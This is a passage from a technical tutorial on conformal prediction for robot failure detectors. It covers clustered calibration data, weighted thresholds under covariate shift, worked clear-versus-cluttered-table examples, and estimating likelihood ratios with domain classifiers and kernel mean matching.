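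Hierarchical conformal prediction gives each of K calibration groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1) and divides it equally among the group's members. It places the remaining 1/(K + 1) on an infinite score, which stands in for the unseen group. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α. With 20 kitchens of 50 rollouts each, every rollout has weight 1/1,050. At α = 10%, the threshold is the 945th smallest score, compared with the 901st if the engineer treats the rollouts as independent.

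With 20 kitchens, the infinite score has a weight of 1/21, or 4.8%, so any target below 4.8% gives an infinite threshold. A target of 5% needs at least 19 kitchens and a target of 1% needs at least 99, regardless of how many rollouts come from each kitchen.

With few groups, the method is also conservative. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that it uses a higher quantile of the observed scores than the target suggests, here 94.5% instead of 90%. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with ten calibration groups of two and a target error rate of 20%, the method's actual error rate was 14.5%. Another method, which pools all the scores when groups are the same size, had an error rate of 23.4%, above the target. With 50 groups of five, the rates were 18.7% and 20.5% respectively, so the choice of method matters most when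 there are few groups.

A simpler remedy is to pick one rollout at random from each kitchen and apply the ordinary conformal rule to those 20. This restores exchangeability but discards 980 rollouts, and a different random pick can give a noticeably different threshold. *Conformal causal inference for cluster randomized trials* (Wang, Li and Yu, 2024) addresses a similar problem in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. To predict the effect on a new cluster, it averages the data within each cluster and calibrates on the averages, so the sample size is the number of clusters.

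Using only successes can leave kitchens with different numbers of examples. A difficult kitchen may yield ten successes from 50 attempts, while an easy one may yield 45. Hierarchical conformal prediction allows such differences but gives each kitchen the same total weight. It therefore bounds the average of the kitchens' false-alarm rates, which can differ from the false-alarm rate across all successes.

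After the move, the engineer may have judged a few rollouts in the new kitchen. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) treats prediction for a group already in the data as a separate task, for which an ordinary conformal threshold based on that group alone is valid. A handful of successes is too few to set that threshold, so the method by Mallick and colleagues combines them with data from the other kitchens. It uses half of the new successes to adapt the score to the new kitchen and the rest for calibration. It also assigns the new kitchen the size of a randomly chosen old kitchen to make it comparable with the old ones. The proof requires a group's size, here its number of successes, to be unrelated to what happens in the group. Success counts from a fixed number of attempts don't meet this requirement, but an engineer could meet it by continuing in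 each old kitchen until the robot has succeeded 50 times.

Hierarchical methods alone solve the clustering problem but not the covariate shift, because they assume that the new kitchens come from the same population as the old ones. *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both for a related task, choosing promising candidates as they arrive from different groups. The method extends to covariate shift and to unseen groups, under separate conditions for each. Its basic guarantee also requires that the order in which groups supply data not depend on the data, which would rule out leaving a kitchen early because the robot keeps failing there.

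For a failure detector, the natural combination is to weight whole kitchens by how typical they are of the new population. The weighting makes the shortage of kitchens worse. If only three of the 20 old kitchens resemble the new ones, the threshold depends mostly on those three, and running another thousand rollouts in them would not increase the number of relevant kitchens.

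## The weighted alarm threshold

An ordinary conformal threshold gives each successful calibration rollout equal weight, wherever it took place. The weighted method of Tibshirani and colleagues instead weights each rollout in proportion to its likelihood ratio w(x), so a rollout from a situation that is common in new scenes moves the threshold more than one from a situation that has become rare. The derivation assumes that engineers know w(x) exactly, but in practice they have to estimate it from unlabelled rollouts.

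### Adding weights instead of counting scores

Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the scores of the successful calibration rollouts, X₁, …, Xₙ their covariates, and x the covariate of the rollout that is about to start. The total weight is

W(x) = w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x).

The method puts a share w(Xᵢ)/W(x) of the probability on each calibration score Vᵢ and the remaining share, w(x)/W(x), on infinity. The threshold q(x) is the 1−α quantile of this distribution, which is the smallest t for which the calibration rollouts with Vᵢ ≤ t have a combined weight of at least (1−α)W(x). The alarm sounds when the failure score exceeds q(x). If all the calibration rollouts together weigh less than (1−α)W(x), q(x) is infinite and the alarm never sounds.

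As shown earlier, w(x) needs no adjustment even though the calibration set contains only successes. When all the weights are equal, each share is 1/(n+1) and q(x) is the ordinary conformal threshold.

The share at infinity belongs to the current rollout. Its score is unknown until the rollout ends, so the method treats it as the highest possible. Leaving this share out makes the threshold too low. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows this with ten equally weighted scores and a 10% target. Without the share, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, and a new success exceeds it with probability 2/11, or 18%. Including the share raises the threshold to the highest of the ten scores and lowers the probability to 1/11, or 9%.

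Because W(x) includes the current rollout's weight, the threshold varies from scene to scene. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that users have to recompute the threshold for every new case. A robot can do this very quickly, and if X is the first image and the instruction, it can do so before it moves.

A larger w(x) puts more probability at infinity, which raises the threshold. The threshold is therefore highest in the situations that the old scenes represented worst. To use a single threshold for all scenes, an engineer can replace w(x) in W(x) with the largest possible value of w. This never lowers the threshold, so the bound on false alarms still holds.

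### Clear and cluttered tables

In the earlier example, cluttered tables make up 20% of old rollouts and 70% of new ones, so their weight is 3.5, compared with 0.375 for clear tables. The robot succeeds in 90% of rollouts at clear tables and 50% at cluttered ones, so about 88 of 100 successful calibration rollouts come from clear tables and 12 from cluttered ones. Suppose the target is α = 10% and clutter disturbs the robot so much that every success at a cluttered table scores higher than every success at a clear one.

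The ordinary threshold is the 91st smallest score, because 0.9 × 101 rounds up to 91. The 88 clear-table scores are all smaller than the 12 cluttered-table scores, so the threshold is the third smallest cluttered-table score. A new success at a cluttered table is equally likely to take any of the 13 possible ranks among those 12 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 10/13, or 77%. A success at a clear table never exceeds it. Cluttered tables account for 56% of successes in new scenes, so the overall false-alarm rate there is 43%.

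The 88 clear-table rollouts have a combined weight of 88 × 0.375 = 33, and the 12 cluttered-table rollouts have 12 × 3.5 = 42. If the current table is cluttered, the current rollout adds 3.5, so the total is W = 33 + 42 + 3.5 = 78.5. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running sum of weights reaches 90% of W, or 70.65. The clear-table scores and the ten lowest cluttered-table scores bring the sum to 68, and the eleventh brings it to 71.5, so the eleventh cluttered-table score is the threshold. If the current table is clear, W is 75.375 and the required sum is 67.8, so the tenth cluttered-table score is the threshold. Every success at a clear table scores below both thresholds.

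| Method | Threshold at a cluttered table | False alarms at cluttered tables | False alarms in new scenes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 3rd of 12 cluttered scores | 77% | 43% |
| Weighted, without the share at infinity | 10th | 23% | 13% |
| Weighted | 11th | 15% | 9% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a similar two-group example. The old data contain too many cases from the low-scoring group, which lowers the ordinary threshold.

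The higher threshold also misses more failures. At a cluttered table, a failure now has to score above 11 of the 12 cluttered-table successes to raise an alarm, instead of above three. At a clear table, it has to score above ten of those 12, even though a much lower threshold would keep false alarms rare there.

With only two kinds of table, an engineer could avoid this by setting an ordinary threshold for each. The 81st-lowest of the 88 scores for clear tables and the highest of the 12 for cluttered ones would give false-alarm rates of 9.0% and 7.7%. This method needs no likelihood ratio, and as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, a guarantee that holds at every covariate value also holds under any covariate shift. But for a 10% target, each kind of scene needs at least nine successes of its own. That is impossible if the covariate is a camera image that never repeats, whereas weighting can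 pool rollouts from different situations.

The example is simple because the weight takes only two values. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies this type of shift, in which the weight depends only on a case's group.

### Why the bound holds

The ordinary proof relied on exchangeability, which made the new success equally likely to hold any rank. After a covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely, but we can still calculate their probabilities.

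Let Zᵢ = (Xᵢ, Vᵢ) describe the i-th successful calibration rollout, and let Zₙ₊₁ describe a new rollout that would succeed if left alone. Let a(z) be the density of these pairs among old successes and b(z) their density among new successes.

1. The rollouts are independent, and the calibration rollouts all come from the same distribution. Their joint density is therefore a(z₁) ⋯ a(zₙ) b(zₙ₊₁).

2. Overlap means that whatever can occur in new scenes could also have occurred in old ones, so the ratio b(z)/a(z) is finite wherever new rollouts can fall. Covariate shift means that scores follow the same distribution at each x, so this ratio depends only on x. It equals c·w(x) for some constant c, and the joint density becomes

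   c·w(xₙ₊₁) × a(z₁) ⋯ a(zₙ₊₁).

3. Suppose an observer sees all n + 1 pairs in a shuffled list and does not know which one is new. The product a(z₁) ⋯ a(zₙ₊₁) is the same in every order, so only the weight of the pair in last place matters. Each pair comes last in n! of the possible orders. The probability that pair i is the new one is therefore

   w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

4. The detector is frozen, so shuffling the rollouts does not change their scores. Given the list, the new score equals vᵢ with the probability in step 3. Let q* be the 1−α quantile of this distribution. By the definition of a quantile, the new score exceeds q* with probability at most α.

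5. The engineer can't compute q* because it uses the new rollout's score. The actual threshold q(x) replaces that score with infinity, which does not change whether the alarm sounds. If the new score is above q*, moving it further up leaves the quantile where it was, so the score also exceeds q(x). If it is at or below q*, moving it up can only raise the quantile, so the score doesn't exceed q(x) either.

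Averaging over all possible lists gives P(alarm | success) ≤ α in new scenes.

The density in step 2 has the property that Tibshirani and colleagues call weighted exchangeability. Random variables are weighted exchangeable if their joint density is a product of one weight function for each variable and a function that does not depend on their order. Ordinary exchangeability is the case where all the weight functions equal 1. Here the calibration rollouts have the weight function 1 and the new rollout has w, up to a constant.

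*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) shows that the shuffled-list argument works for any joint density, but in general the calculation requires the full joint density and a sum over all (n+1)! orders. Under covariate shift, the calculation reduces to n + 1 weights.

Their analysis also shows that the distribution of new scenes must not depend on the calibration data. Suppose a company studies the calibration scores and then sends the robot to the kinds of kitchen where its scores were lowest. The density of the new rollout then depends on z₁, …, zₙ, and the product in step 1 is wrong. Prinster and colleagues derive different weights for systems that choose their next data point based on earlier ones.

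### Effective sample size

A weighted threshold based on 100 rollouts is usually less stable than an ordinary one, because a few heavy rollouts have most of the influence. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²).

The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted rollouts would give an equally precise threshold. It equals n, the number of rollouts, when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one rollout's weight is many times the total weight of the others. For the 88 clear and 12 cluttered tables, it is 75²/159.4, or about 35.

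The formula uses only the weights, but precision also depends on which scores carry them. Pournaderi derives the large-sample variance of a detector's long-run false-alarm rate across calibration sets. For a failure detector it can be written as

variance ≈ [α²K² + (1 − 2α)T] / n.

Both K² and T use the likelihood ratio among successes, which in the example is 0.50 for clear tables and 4.63 for cluttered ones. K² is the average of this ratio over new successes, and n_eff approaches n/K² in large samples. T is the same average, except that successes outside the top-scoring share α count as zero.

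In the example, K² is 2.83. The top-scoring 10% of new successes all come from cluttered tables, so T is 0.1 × 4.63 = 0.46. The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is then about 6.3 percentage points, the same as for an ordinary threshold set with about 23 calibration rollouts. By this measure, the 100 weighted rollouts are equivalent to 23 equally weighted ones, not 35.

Pournaderi also compares three shifts with the same K². The variance was lowest when the heavy weights fell on low scores and about twice as high when they fell on high scores. Failure detectors are likely to have heavy weights on high scores, because the situations that become more common after a move are often ones the policy has had less training on, and successes in those situations tend to score high.

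For some shifts the average of the squared ratio is infinite. Pournaderi proves that the spread then shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of rollouts no longer halves it.

### When the alarm can never sound

The threshold is infinite when the current rollout's share of the total weight, w(x)/W(x), is greater than α. It is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least (1/α − 1)·w(x), which is nine times w(x) when α is 0.1.

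Suppose the calibration set has only 20 successes, 18 from clear tables and two from cluttered ones. Their weights add up to 13.75, but a finite threshold for a rollout at a cluttered table requires a total of at least 9 × 3.5 = 31.5. The rollout's own weight, which is placed at infinity, makes up 3.5/17.25, or 20%, of the total, so the threshold is infinite. At a clear table, the threshold is the higher of the two cluttered-table scores, and no success at a clear table scores above it.

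The false-alarm rate in new scenes is therefore zero, and the guarantee holds. But cluttered tables produce 35 of every 38 failures in new scenes, and the detector misses all 35. Setting a finite threshold for cluttered tables requires about 42 calibration successes in the usual mix, compared with nine under equal weights.

The effective sample size gives some warning in this case, because it is 7 for the 20 rollouts and an ordinary threshold needs at least nine. It can also fail to reveal the problem at all. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) describes a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old population and about 1% of the new one. The likelihood ratio is about 21 in the subgroup and 0.99 elsewhere.

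If the subgroup is glass tables, a set of 100 calibration successes will probably include none of them. In that case, all its weights are equal and its effective sample size is 100. With a 5% target, the alarm can work at a glass table only if the total calibration weight is at least 19 × 21, or about 400. The set's total is only 99, so the alarm is off at every glass table. An engineer can find such cases only by checking the share w(x)/W(x) for each new rollout.

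*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes the same problem in anomaly detection, using p-values. For a failure detector, the p-value is the share of total weight on scores at least as high as the current rollout's, including the current rollout's own weight. The alarm sounds when the p-value is at most α, but the p-value can't fall below the current rollout's own share, which is 20% for a cluttered table in the set of 20. The paper fits a smooth curve to the weighted scores, which allows lower p-values. This can let the alarm sound again, but the threshold may then lie above every calibration score, where the false-alarm rate depends on whether the curve has the right shape.

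Another option is to randomise the alarm decision. The rule in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each new case. A detector could multiply the current rollout's share by U when it computes the p-value. At a cluttered table in the 20-rollout example, a score above all the calibration scores would then have a 49% chance of setting off the alarm.

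The false-alarm rate under this rule is exactly α. This follows from step 3 of the proof, because the new score is a random draw from the weighted list and U spreads each draw evenly over its share. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2024) states a closely related result as a conjecture and supports it with simulations. But few operators would accept an alarm that depends on a random number unrelated to whether the robot is failing.

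### Weighting a time-varying band

The same method works for an alarm threshold that changes during the rollout, as long as each calibration rollout has one score and one weight. For the functional band, the score is Dᵢ, the rollout's largest adjusted deviation from the mean. The engineer gives each Dᵢ the weight w(Xᵢ), puts the current rollout's share of the weight at infinity, and takes the 1−α quantile h(x). The threshold at step t is μₜ + h(x)σₜ. The same proof applies with Dᵢ in place of Vᵢ. Using a separate quantile at each step would invalidate the bound, as it would for the ordinary band.

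Several existing detectors already reduce each rollout to one number, so weights would be easy to add. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which represents a scene as a graph of objects, sets the width of its band from each calibration episode's largest deviation from the average. It uses the plain quantile without the finite-sample correction, so it treats its error level as approximate. A weighted version would need the share at infinity to get an exact bound. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the failure score over time and keeps the highest value. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold when the environment, the hardware or the operator's behaviour changes. Weights could address the changes that appear in X.

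An engineer may also weight the separate rollouts used to compute the curves μₜ and σₜ. Without weights, μₜ mostly reflects clear tables, so a normal rollout at a cluttered table may lie far above it throughout. A weighted mean is closer to a typical successful rollout in new scenes. Errors in these weights cannot invalidate the bound, because the curves are part of the frozen detector.

If half of the 100 successful rollouts are set aside for the curves, about 44 clear-table and six cluttered-table rollouts remain for setting the threshold h(x). If their deviations are ordered like the scores in the example, the threshold at a cluttered table is the highest of the six cluttered-table deviations. The false-alarm rate in new scenes is then about 8%, but a single unusual rollout can determine h(x).

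### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from airfoils, which are sections of aircraft wing. They predicted the noise level from five covariates, including the sound frequency and the angle of the airfoil. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a random quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and tested on the remaining half. The score was the absolute error of the regression. They aimed for intervals that contain the true noise level 90% of the time. A noise level outside its interval corresponds to a false alarm in failure detection.

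"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" creates a shift by resampling the test data with probabilities proportional to exp(x₅ − x₁), where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ is the logarithm of a thickness measured on one side of the airfoil. The same formula gives the true likelihood ratio up to a constant factor.

| Test data | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Ordinary conformal | 90.2% |
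| Shifted | Ordinary conformal | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, estimated ratio | 91.0% |

The shift raised the error rate from 9.8% to 17.8%, and using the true weights lowered it to 9.2%. Estimating the ratio with either logistic regression or random forests gave 91.0% coverage.

Coverage varied more between trials with weights under the shift than without a shift. To find out why, Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted data, with the number of calibration points cut to the effective sample size. The spread was almost the same, so they concluded that the smaller effective sample fully explained the extra variation. Pournaderi's later comparison of shifts with equal K² shows that other data may not give such a close match.

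The weighted intervals were also longer than the ordinary ones with the same effective sample size, because the regression was fitted to data from before the shift. Similarly, a failure detector trained in old scenes may give scores that separate successes from failures less well in new scenes. Weighting can then raise the threshold to control false alarms, but it does not improve the scores.

### An average over scenes and calibration sets

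The guarantee bounds the average false-alarm rate over the new scenes. In the clear-and-cluttered example, the rate is 9% overall but 15% at cluttered tables and zero at clear ones. A customer whose tables are all cluttered would see more false alarms than the target allows. An engineer can get a bound for that customer by treating cluttered tables as the entire new population. The clear-table rollouts then have zero weight, the threshold is the highest of the 12 cluttered-table scores, and the false-alarm rate is 7.7%.

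The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Farid, Snyder and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022). They trained failure predictors for a drone avoiding obstacles and an arm grasping mugs, and compared their approach with conformal prediction on a toy problem. In the toy problem, the predictor is given one of two numbers, and a failure occurs if their sum reaches a set value. Across many training sets, the conformal predictors met a 5% error limit on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

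Farid and colleagues preferred PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold with high probability over the training set. They considered a high-probability version of conformal prediction computationally intractable except in very simple settings. The PAC-Bayes bounds required much more data. For the drone, they used 10,000 simulated environments to train an initial distribution over predictors and another 10,000 to optimise the bound. In the standard setting, the bound on the share of wrong predictions was 12.8%, and the actual share in simulation was 10.1%.

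That objection does not apply to a detector calibrated on separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain how to use the Beta distribution to calculate how much stricter the target must be when the weights are equal. Weighting tends to make extreme error rates more common across calibration sets, according to *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024). About one in eight calibration sets with 88 clear-table and 12 cluttered-table successes gives a long-run false-alarm rate above 15% in new scenes, compared with about one in 18 for an ordinary threshold set from 100 successes without any shift.

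In *Sharp training-conditional coverage*, Pournaderi corrects the weighted threshold by raising the quantile from 1 − α to 1 − α + γ, where γ depends on the number of rollouts, the likelihood ratio and the desired confidence. Suppose the engineer in the clear-and-cluttered example wants a false-alarm rate below 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets. The main formula then needs about 235 successes to give a usable threshold, and with 1,000 successes it uses the 94.5% quantile. The formula assumes that the engineer knows the likelihood ratio, including its largest value.

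The guarantee sets no useful lower limit on false alarms. With equal weights and no ties, the false-alarm rate can fall below α by at most 1/(n+1), so a much lower rate would suggest a problem. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that weighting removes this check, because the rate can then fall below α by as much as the largest single share of the weight. At a cluttered table, that share is 4.5% with 100 successes and 20% with 20. A weighted detector that raises no false alarms may be working well, or its threshold may be too high to detect failures.

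## Estimating the likelihood ratio from unlabelled rollouts

An engineer who moves a robot to new kitchens has to estimate the likelihood ratio w(x) by comparing covariates from old and new scenes, whereas researchers who create a shift by resampling know w(x) because they chose it. Here the covariate is the first image and the instruction, or a list of numbers computed from them.

### Three sets of data

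The engineer needs three sets of data with no rollout in common:

1. covariates from old rollouts, successes and failures alike;
2. covariates from new rollouts, whose outcomes can stay unknown;
3. successful old rollouts with their scores, for calibration.

A simple way to get both old sets is to divide the old rollouts at random before looking at their outcomes. One part supplies covariates for the estimate, and the successes in the other part become the calibration rollouts. New covariates are easy to collect because they exist before the robot moves. An engineer can photograph tables in the new kitchens without running the robot, as long as the tables look the way they will when the robot starts work.

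The estimate of w must exclude the calibration rollouts because the proof of the bound treats w as a function fixed in advance, so that a rollout has the same weight whether it is a calibration rollout or the new one. If the engineer trains a flexible classifier on the calibration images, labelled "old", the classifier can memorise them and give them very low weights, while the current rollout, which was not in the training data, gets a normal weight. The current rollout's share of the total weight, which is placed at infinity, then grows and raises the threshold, in the extreme case until the alarm can never sound.

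A ratio estimated from separate data may still be wrong, but it is equally wrong for old and new rollouts with the same covariate. The proof therefore holds exactly for a population whose covariate density is proportional to ŵ(x)p(x), where ŵ is the estimated ratio. The remaining source of error is the difference between that population and the real new scenes.

Published tests often skip this separation. In the airfoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues trained their classifiers on the same covariates they used for calibration and testing, yet the estimated weights worked about as well as the true ones. *JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) did the same with a related conformal method on five datasets of 5 to 99 features. Over 1,000 repetitions, coverage varied about as much with estimated weights as with true ones. Conditions were favourable in both tests because the covariates were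 short lists of numbers and the logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function, as logistic regression assumes. Random forests also did well without that assumption, but a classifier can memorise far more from camera images than from such short lists.

Sampling error matters even when the covariate is as simple as clutter. In the running example, a success at a cluttered table should count 9.3 times as much as one at a clear table. An estimate of this factor from 200 old and 50 new rollouts will fall between about 5 and 19 in 95% of cases. With 88 clear-table and 12 cluttered-table successes and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, a factor of 5 gives a rate of 13% in new scenes, and a factor of 19 gives 4%. With ten times as many rollouts, the 95% range narrows to between about 7.5 and 12, and every value in it gives the same 9% rate as the true factor.

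### Counting rollouts, not frames

Fifty new 20-second rollouts filmed at ten frames per second contain 10,000 frames but are only 50 draws from the new scenes. If an engineer splits the frames at random into training and test sets, nearly identical frames from the same rollout end up in both, so the test result is a poor guide to how the classifier will perform on an unseen rollout. Later frames also show what the robot has done so far, such as knocking over a cup, so the classifier's output may reflect how well the robot performs instead of which scene it is in.

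Similarly, all rollouts from the same kitchen should go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the classifier can score well on the test set by recognising features of that kitchen, such as its tiles.

### The domain classifier

A domain classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a covariate comes from a new scene. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pool the N old covariates, labelled C = 0, with the M new ones, labelled C = 1.
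2. Train a classifier whose output p̂(x) estimates P(C = 1 | x).
3. Check its probabilities on held-out rollouts and correct them if necessary.
4. Freeze it, and compute ŵ(x) = p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) for each calibration rollout and for the current rollout.

Bayes' rule explains the formula. In the pool, new covariates have density proportional to M·q(x) and old ones to N·p(x), so

P(C = 1 | x) = M·q(x) / (M·q(x) + N·p(x)).

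Dividing by P(C = 0 | x) gives the odds:

P(C = 1 | x)/P(C = 0 | x) = (M/N) · w(x).

The constant factor M/N cancels in the weighted threshold. With equal sample sizes, the factor is 1 and the odds equal the likelihood ratio. *Discriminative versus Generative Approaches to Simulation-based Inference* (2025) reports that particle physicists have known this for many years. An engineer who caps the weights at a fixed value has to put the factor back, because the cap's effect depends on the scale of the weights.

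For example, 80 of 400 old rollouts and 70 of 100 new ones might be at cluttered tables, and the rest at clear ones. A perfect classifier would then give a rollout at a cluttered table a 70/150, or 47%, probability of being new, and one at a clear table a 30/350, or 8.6%, probability. The corresponding odds are 0.875 and 0.094. Multiplying them by N/M = 4, the number of old rollouts divided by the number of new ones, gives the true likelihood ratios, 3.5 and 0.375.

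How flexible the classifier should be depends on the data. In the airfoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues found that random forests output a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which makes the weight infinite. They therefore restricted the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the odds at 99. The random forests also gave more variable prediction intervals than logistic regression, and some were much longer. In failure detection, this corresponds to a threshold that is sometimes far too high. When there was no shift, the logistic weights made almost no difference, while the random-forest weights made coverage slightly more variable.

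*E-valuator* (2025), which judges the runs of AI agents from a verifier's scores, is somewhat encouraging about sample size. It estimates a ratio between the two outcome classes with logistic regression, and a few hundred calibration points were enough to control false alarms and outperform other methods at detection. But its threshold comes from a procedure that is valid for any score, so a poor ratio would reduce detections without breaking the false-alarm bound. A weighted conformal threshold could break that bound if the ratio is poor.

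### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

A classifier can rank rollouts perfectly and still give the wrong odds. Suppose strong regularisation, which keeps a model's outputs close together, halves the difference in log odds between clear and cluttered tables. A cluttered-table success then gets 3.1 times the weight of a clear-table success, instead of 9.3 times. The ranking is unchanged, but the threshold at a cluttered table drops from the 11th to the 9th of the 12 cluttered-table scores, and the false-alarm rate in new scenes rises from 9% to 17%.

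Classifier errors do the most damage when the probability is near 1. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) give a general argument for this in *KMM-CP*. For example, if the true probability is 0.99 and the classifier outputs 0.9999, the error is less than one percentage point, but the estimated odds are 9,999 instead of 99.

*A Guide to Constraining Effective Field Theories with Machine Learning* (2018) notes that the output of a classifier that separates two samples well may be only an approximately monotonic function of the likelihood ratio. A standard correction from particle physics, where classifiers compare simulated collisions, is to estimate the density of the classifier's scalar output in each sample, for example with histograms, and divide one density by the other.

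Suppose a robotics engineer holds out 100 old rollouts and 50 new ones. If four old rollouts and 20 new ones have outputs above 0.8, the corrected ratio in that bin is (20/50)/(4/100) = 10. Two more old rollouts in the bin would reduce it to 6.7, and two fewer would raise it to 20. Bins with the largest weights contain few old rollouts, so the correction is least precise for the weights that matter most. To make it more precise, a robot team has to run more rollouts, whereas physicists can simulate more collisions.

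Calibration also can't add information that the classifier missed. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) explains that even a poor classifier's output can have well-calibrated densities. In the extreme case, a classifier outputs the same number for every image, so its corrected ratio is 1 everywhere and the weights have no effect. The corrected weights in effect use the classifier's output as the covariate, so they restore the bound only if successful rollouts with the same output have the same score distribution in old and new scenes.

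### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching chooses weights for the old rollouts so that their weighted average matches the average of the new ones across a large set of features. It does this without estimating probabilities or densities. Huang, Smola and colleagues introduced the method in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006).

Let x₁, …, x_N be the old covariates, z₁, …, z_M the new ones, and φ(x) the list of features. The method chooses β₁, …, β_N to minimise

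‖ (1/N) Σᵢ βᵢφ(xᵢ) − (1/M) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B for every i and |(1/N) Σᵢ βᵢ − 1| ≤ ε.

The list of features may be infinitely long, but the computation needs only a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two covariates are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical covariates and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Leaving out a constant, the objective becomes

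(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢβⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/(NM)) Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢk(xᵢ, zⱼ).

The first sum penalizes large weights on old rollouts that resemble one another, which spreads the weight across a cluster of similar rollouts. The second favors weight on old rollouts that resemble many new ones. The result is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

The cap B stops any single rollout from dominating. The mass constraint keeps the average weight close to 1 because the true ratio averages 1 over old scenes. In a finite sample, even the average of the true weights varies slightly around 1, with a standard deviation of at most B/(2√N), so Huang and colleagues recommend a tolerance ε on the order of B/√N.

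With a kernel that is 1 for two tables of the same kind and 0 otherwise, matching the averages means matching the shares of clear and cluttered tables. The solution is the true ratio, 0.375 for clear tables and 3.5 for cluttered ones. With a cap of B = 2 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the weights become 0.625 and 2, so a cluttered-table success counts only 3.2 times as much as a clear-table one. The false-alarm rate is again 17%, because a cap below the true ratio leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

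With unlimited data, the method recovers the true ratio if there is overlap and the kernel is universal, meaning that its features can approximate any continuous function. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) restates these conditions. For finite samples, Huang and colleagues bound the mismatch between the two averages when the weights are correct. The bound is proportional to √(B²/N + 1/M), where B is the largest value of the ratio. It does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it grows with B. When B is 30, 900 old rollouts tighten the bound only about as much as one would if B were 1. Huang and colleagues also stress that the result does not guarantee that the estimated weights are close to the true ones.

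*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) studies how well weights estimate an average in new scenes, which is relevant here because the share of scores below a threshold is an average. It reports that, in a simple case, the standard analysis of kernel mean matching shows no asymptotic gain in sample size over a naive method. It also reports that classifier-based weights previously had no guarantee covering the whole procedure, and provides one for logistic regression under specific model assumptions.

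The method is also hard to use for an alarm threshold because it returns one weight for each old rollout in the optimisation, not a formula for w(x). Calibration rollouts outside the optimisation and the rollout about to start therefore get no weight. An engineer could fit a smooth function to the weights and apply it to both. For the rollout about to start, a cautious alternative is to use the cap B as its weight, because a larger weight at infinity can only raise the threshold. But with 100 calibration rollouts whose weights average 1 and a 10% target, the threshold is finite only if B is at most 11. Huang and colleagues used a cap of 1,000, but their experiments were about training predictors, not setting thresholds.

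### KMM-CP and its selective version

KMM-CP combines kernel mean matching with conformal prediction. Laghuvarapu and colleagues run the matching on the calibration covariates themselves and omit the weight that weighted conformal prediction places at infinity for the test point. As a result, the threshold is the same for every new case, but the finite-sample guarantee becomes approximate instead of exact.

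Their error bound shows what good weights have to achieve. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration outcomes, coverage differs from its target by at most

B_H · MMD + 2ε_∞ + (5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √n_eff.

MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the weighted calibration covariates and the new population in the kernel's feature space. B_H measures how complicated the relation between covariates and scores is, and ε_∞ measures how badly the kernel approximates it. The last term depends on the effective sample size, n_eff. Extreme weights may reduce the discrepancy but also reduce n_eff, so the weights have to balance the two.

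The bound is more useful for understanding coverage error than for calculating a guarantee. With n_eff = 35, as in the running example, and δ = 0.1, the last term alone is 1.03, already more than the largest possible coverage error, 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would require an effective sample size of nearly 15,000.

The selective version declines cases that the old data support poorly. It gives each new case a number aⱼ between 0 and 1 and matches the weighted old average to (1/M) Σⱼ aⱼφ(zⱼ), while keeping the average of the aⱼ at or above a chosen minimum. Most of the aⱼ end up near 0 or 1. The method drops the cases with low values, then reruns the ordinary matching and makes predictions for the rest. A robot could similarly hand over to a person in scenes that the calibration data barely cover. But the selection works on a whole batch of new covariates, so a robot that meets one table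 at a time would need a rule for accepting or declining each one.

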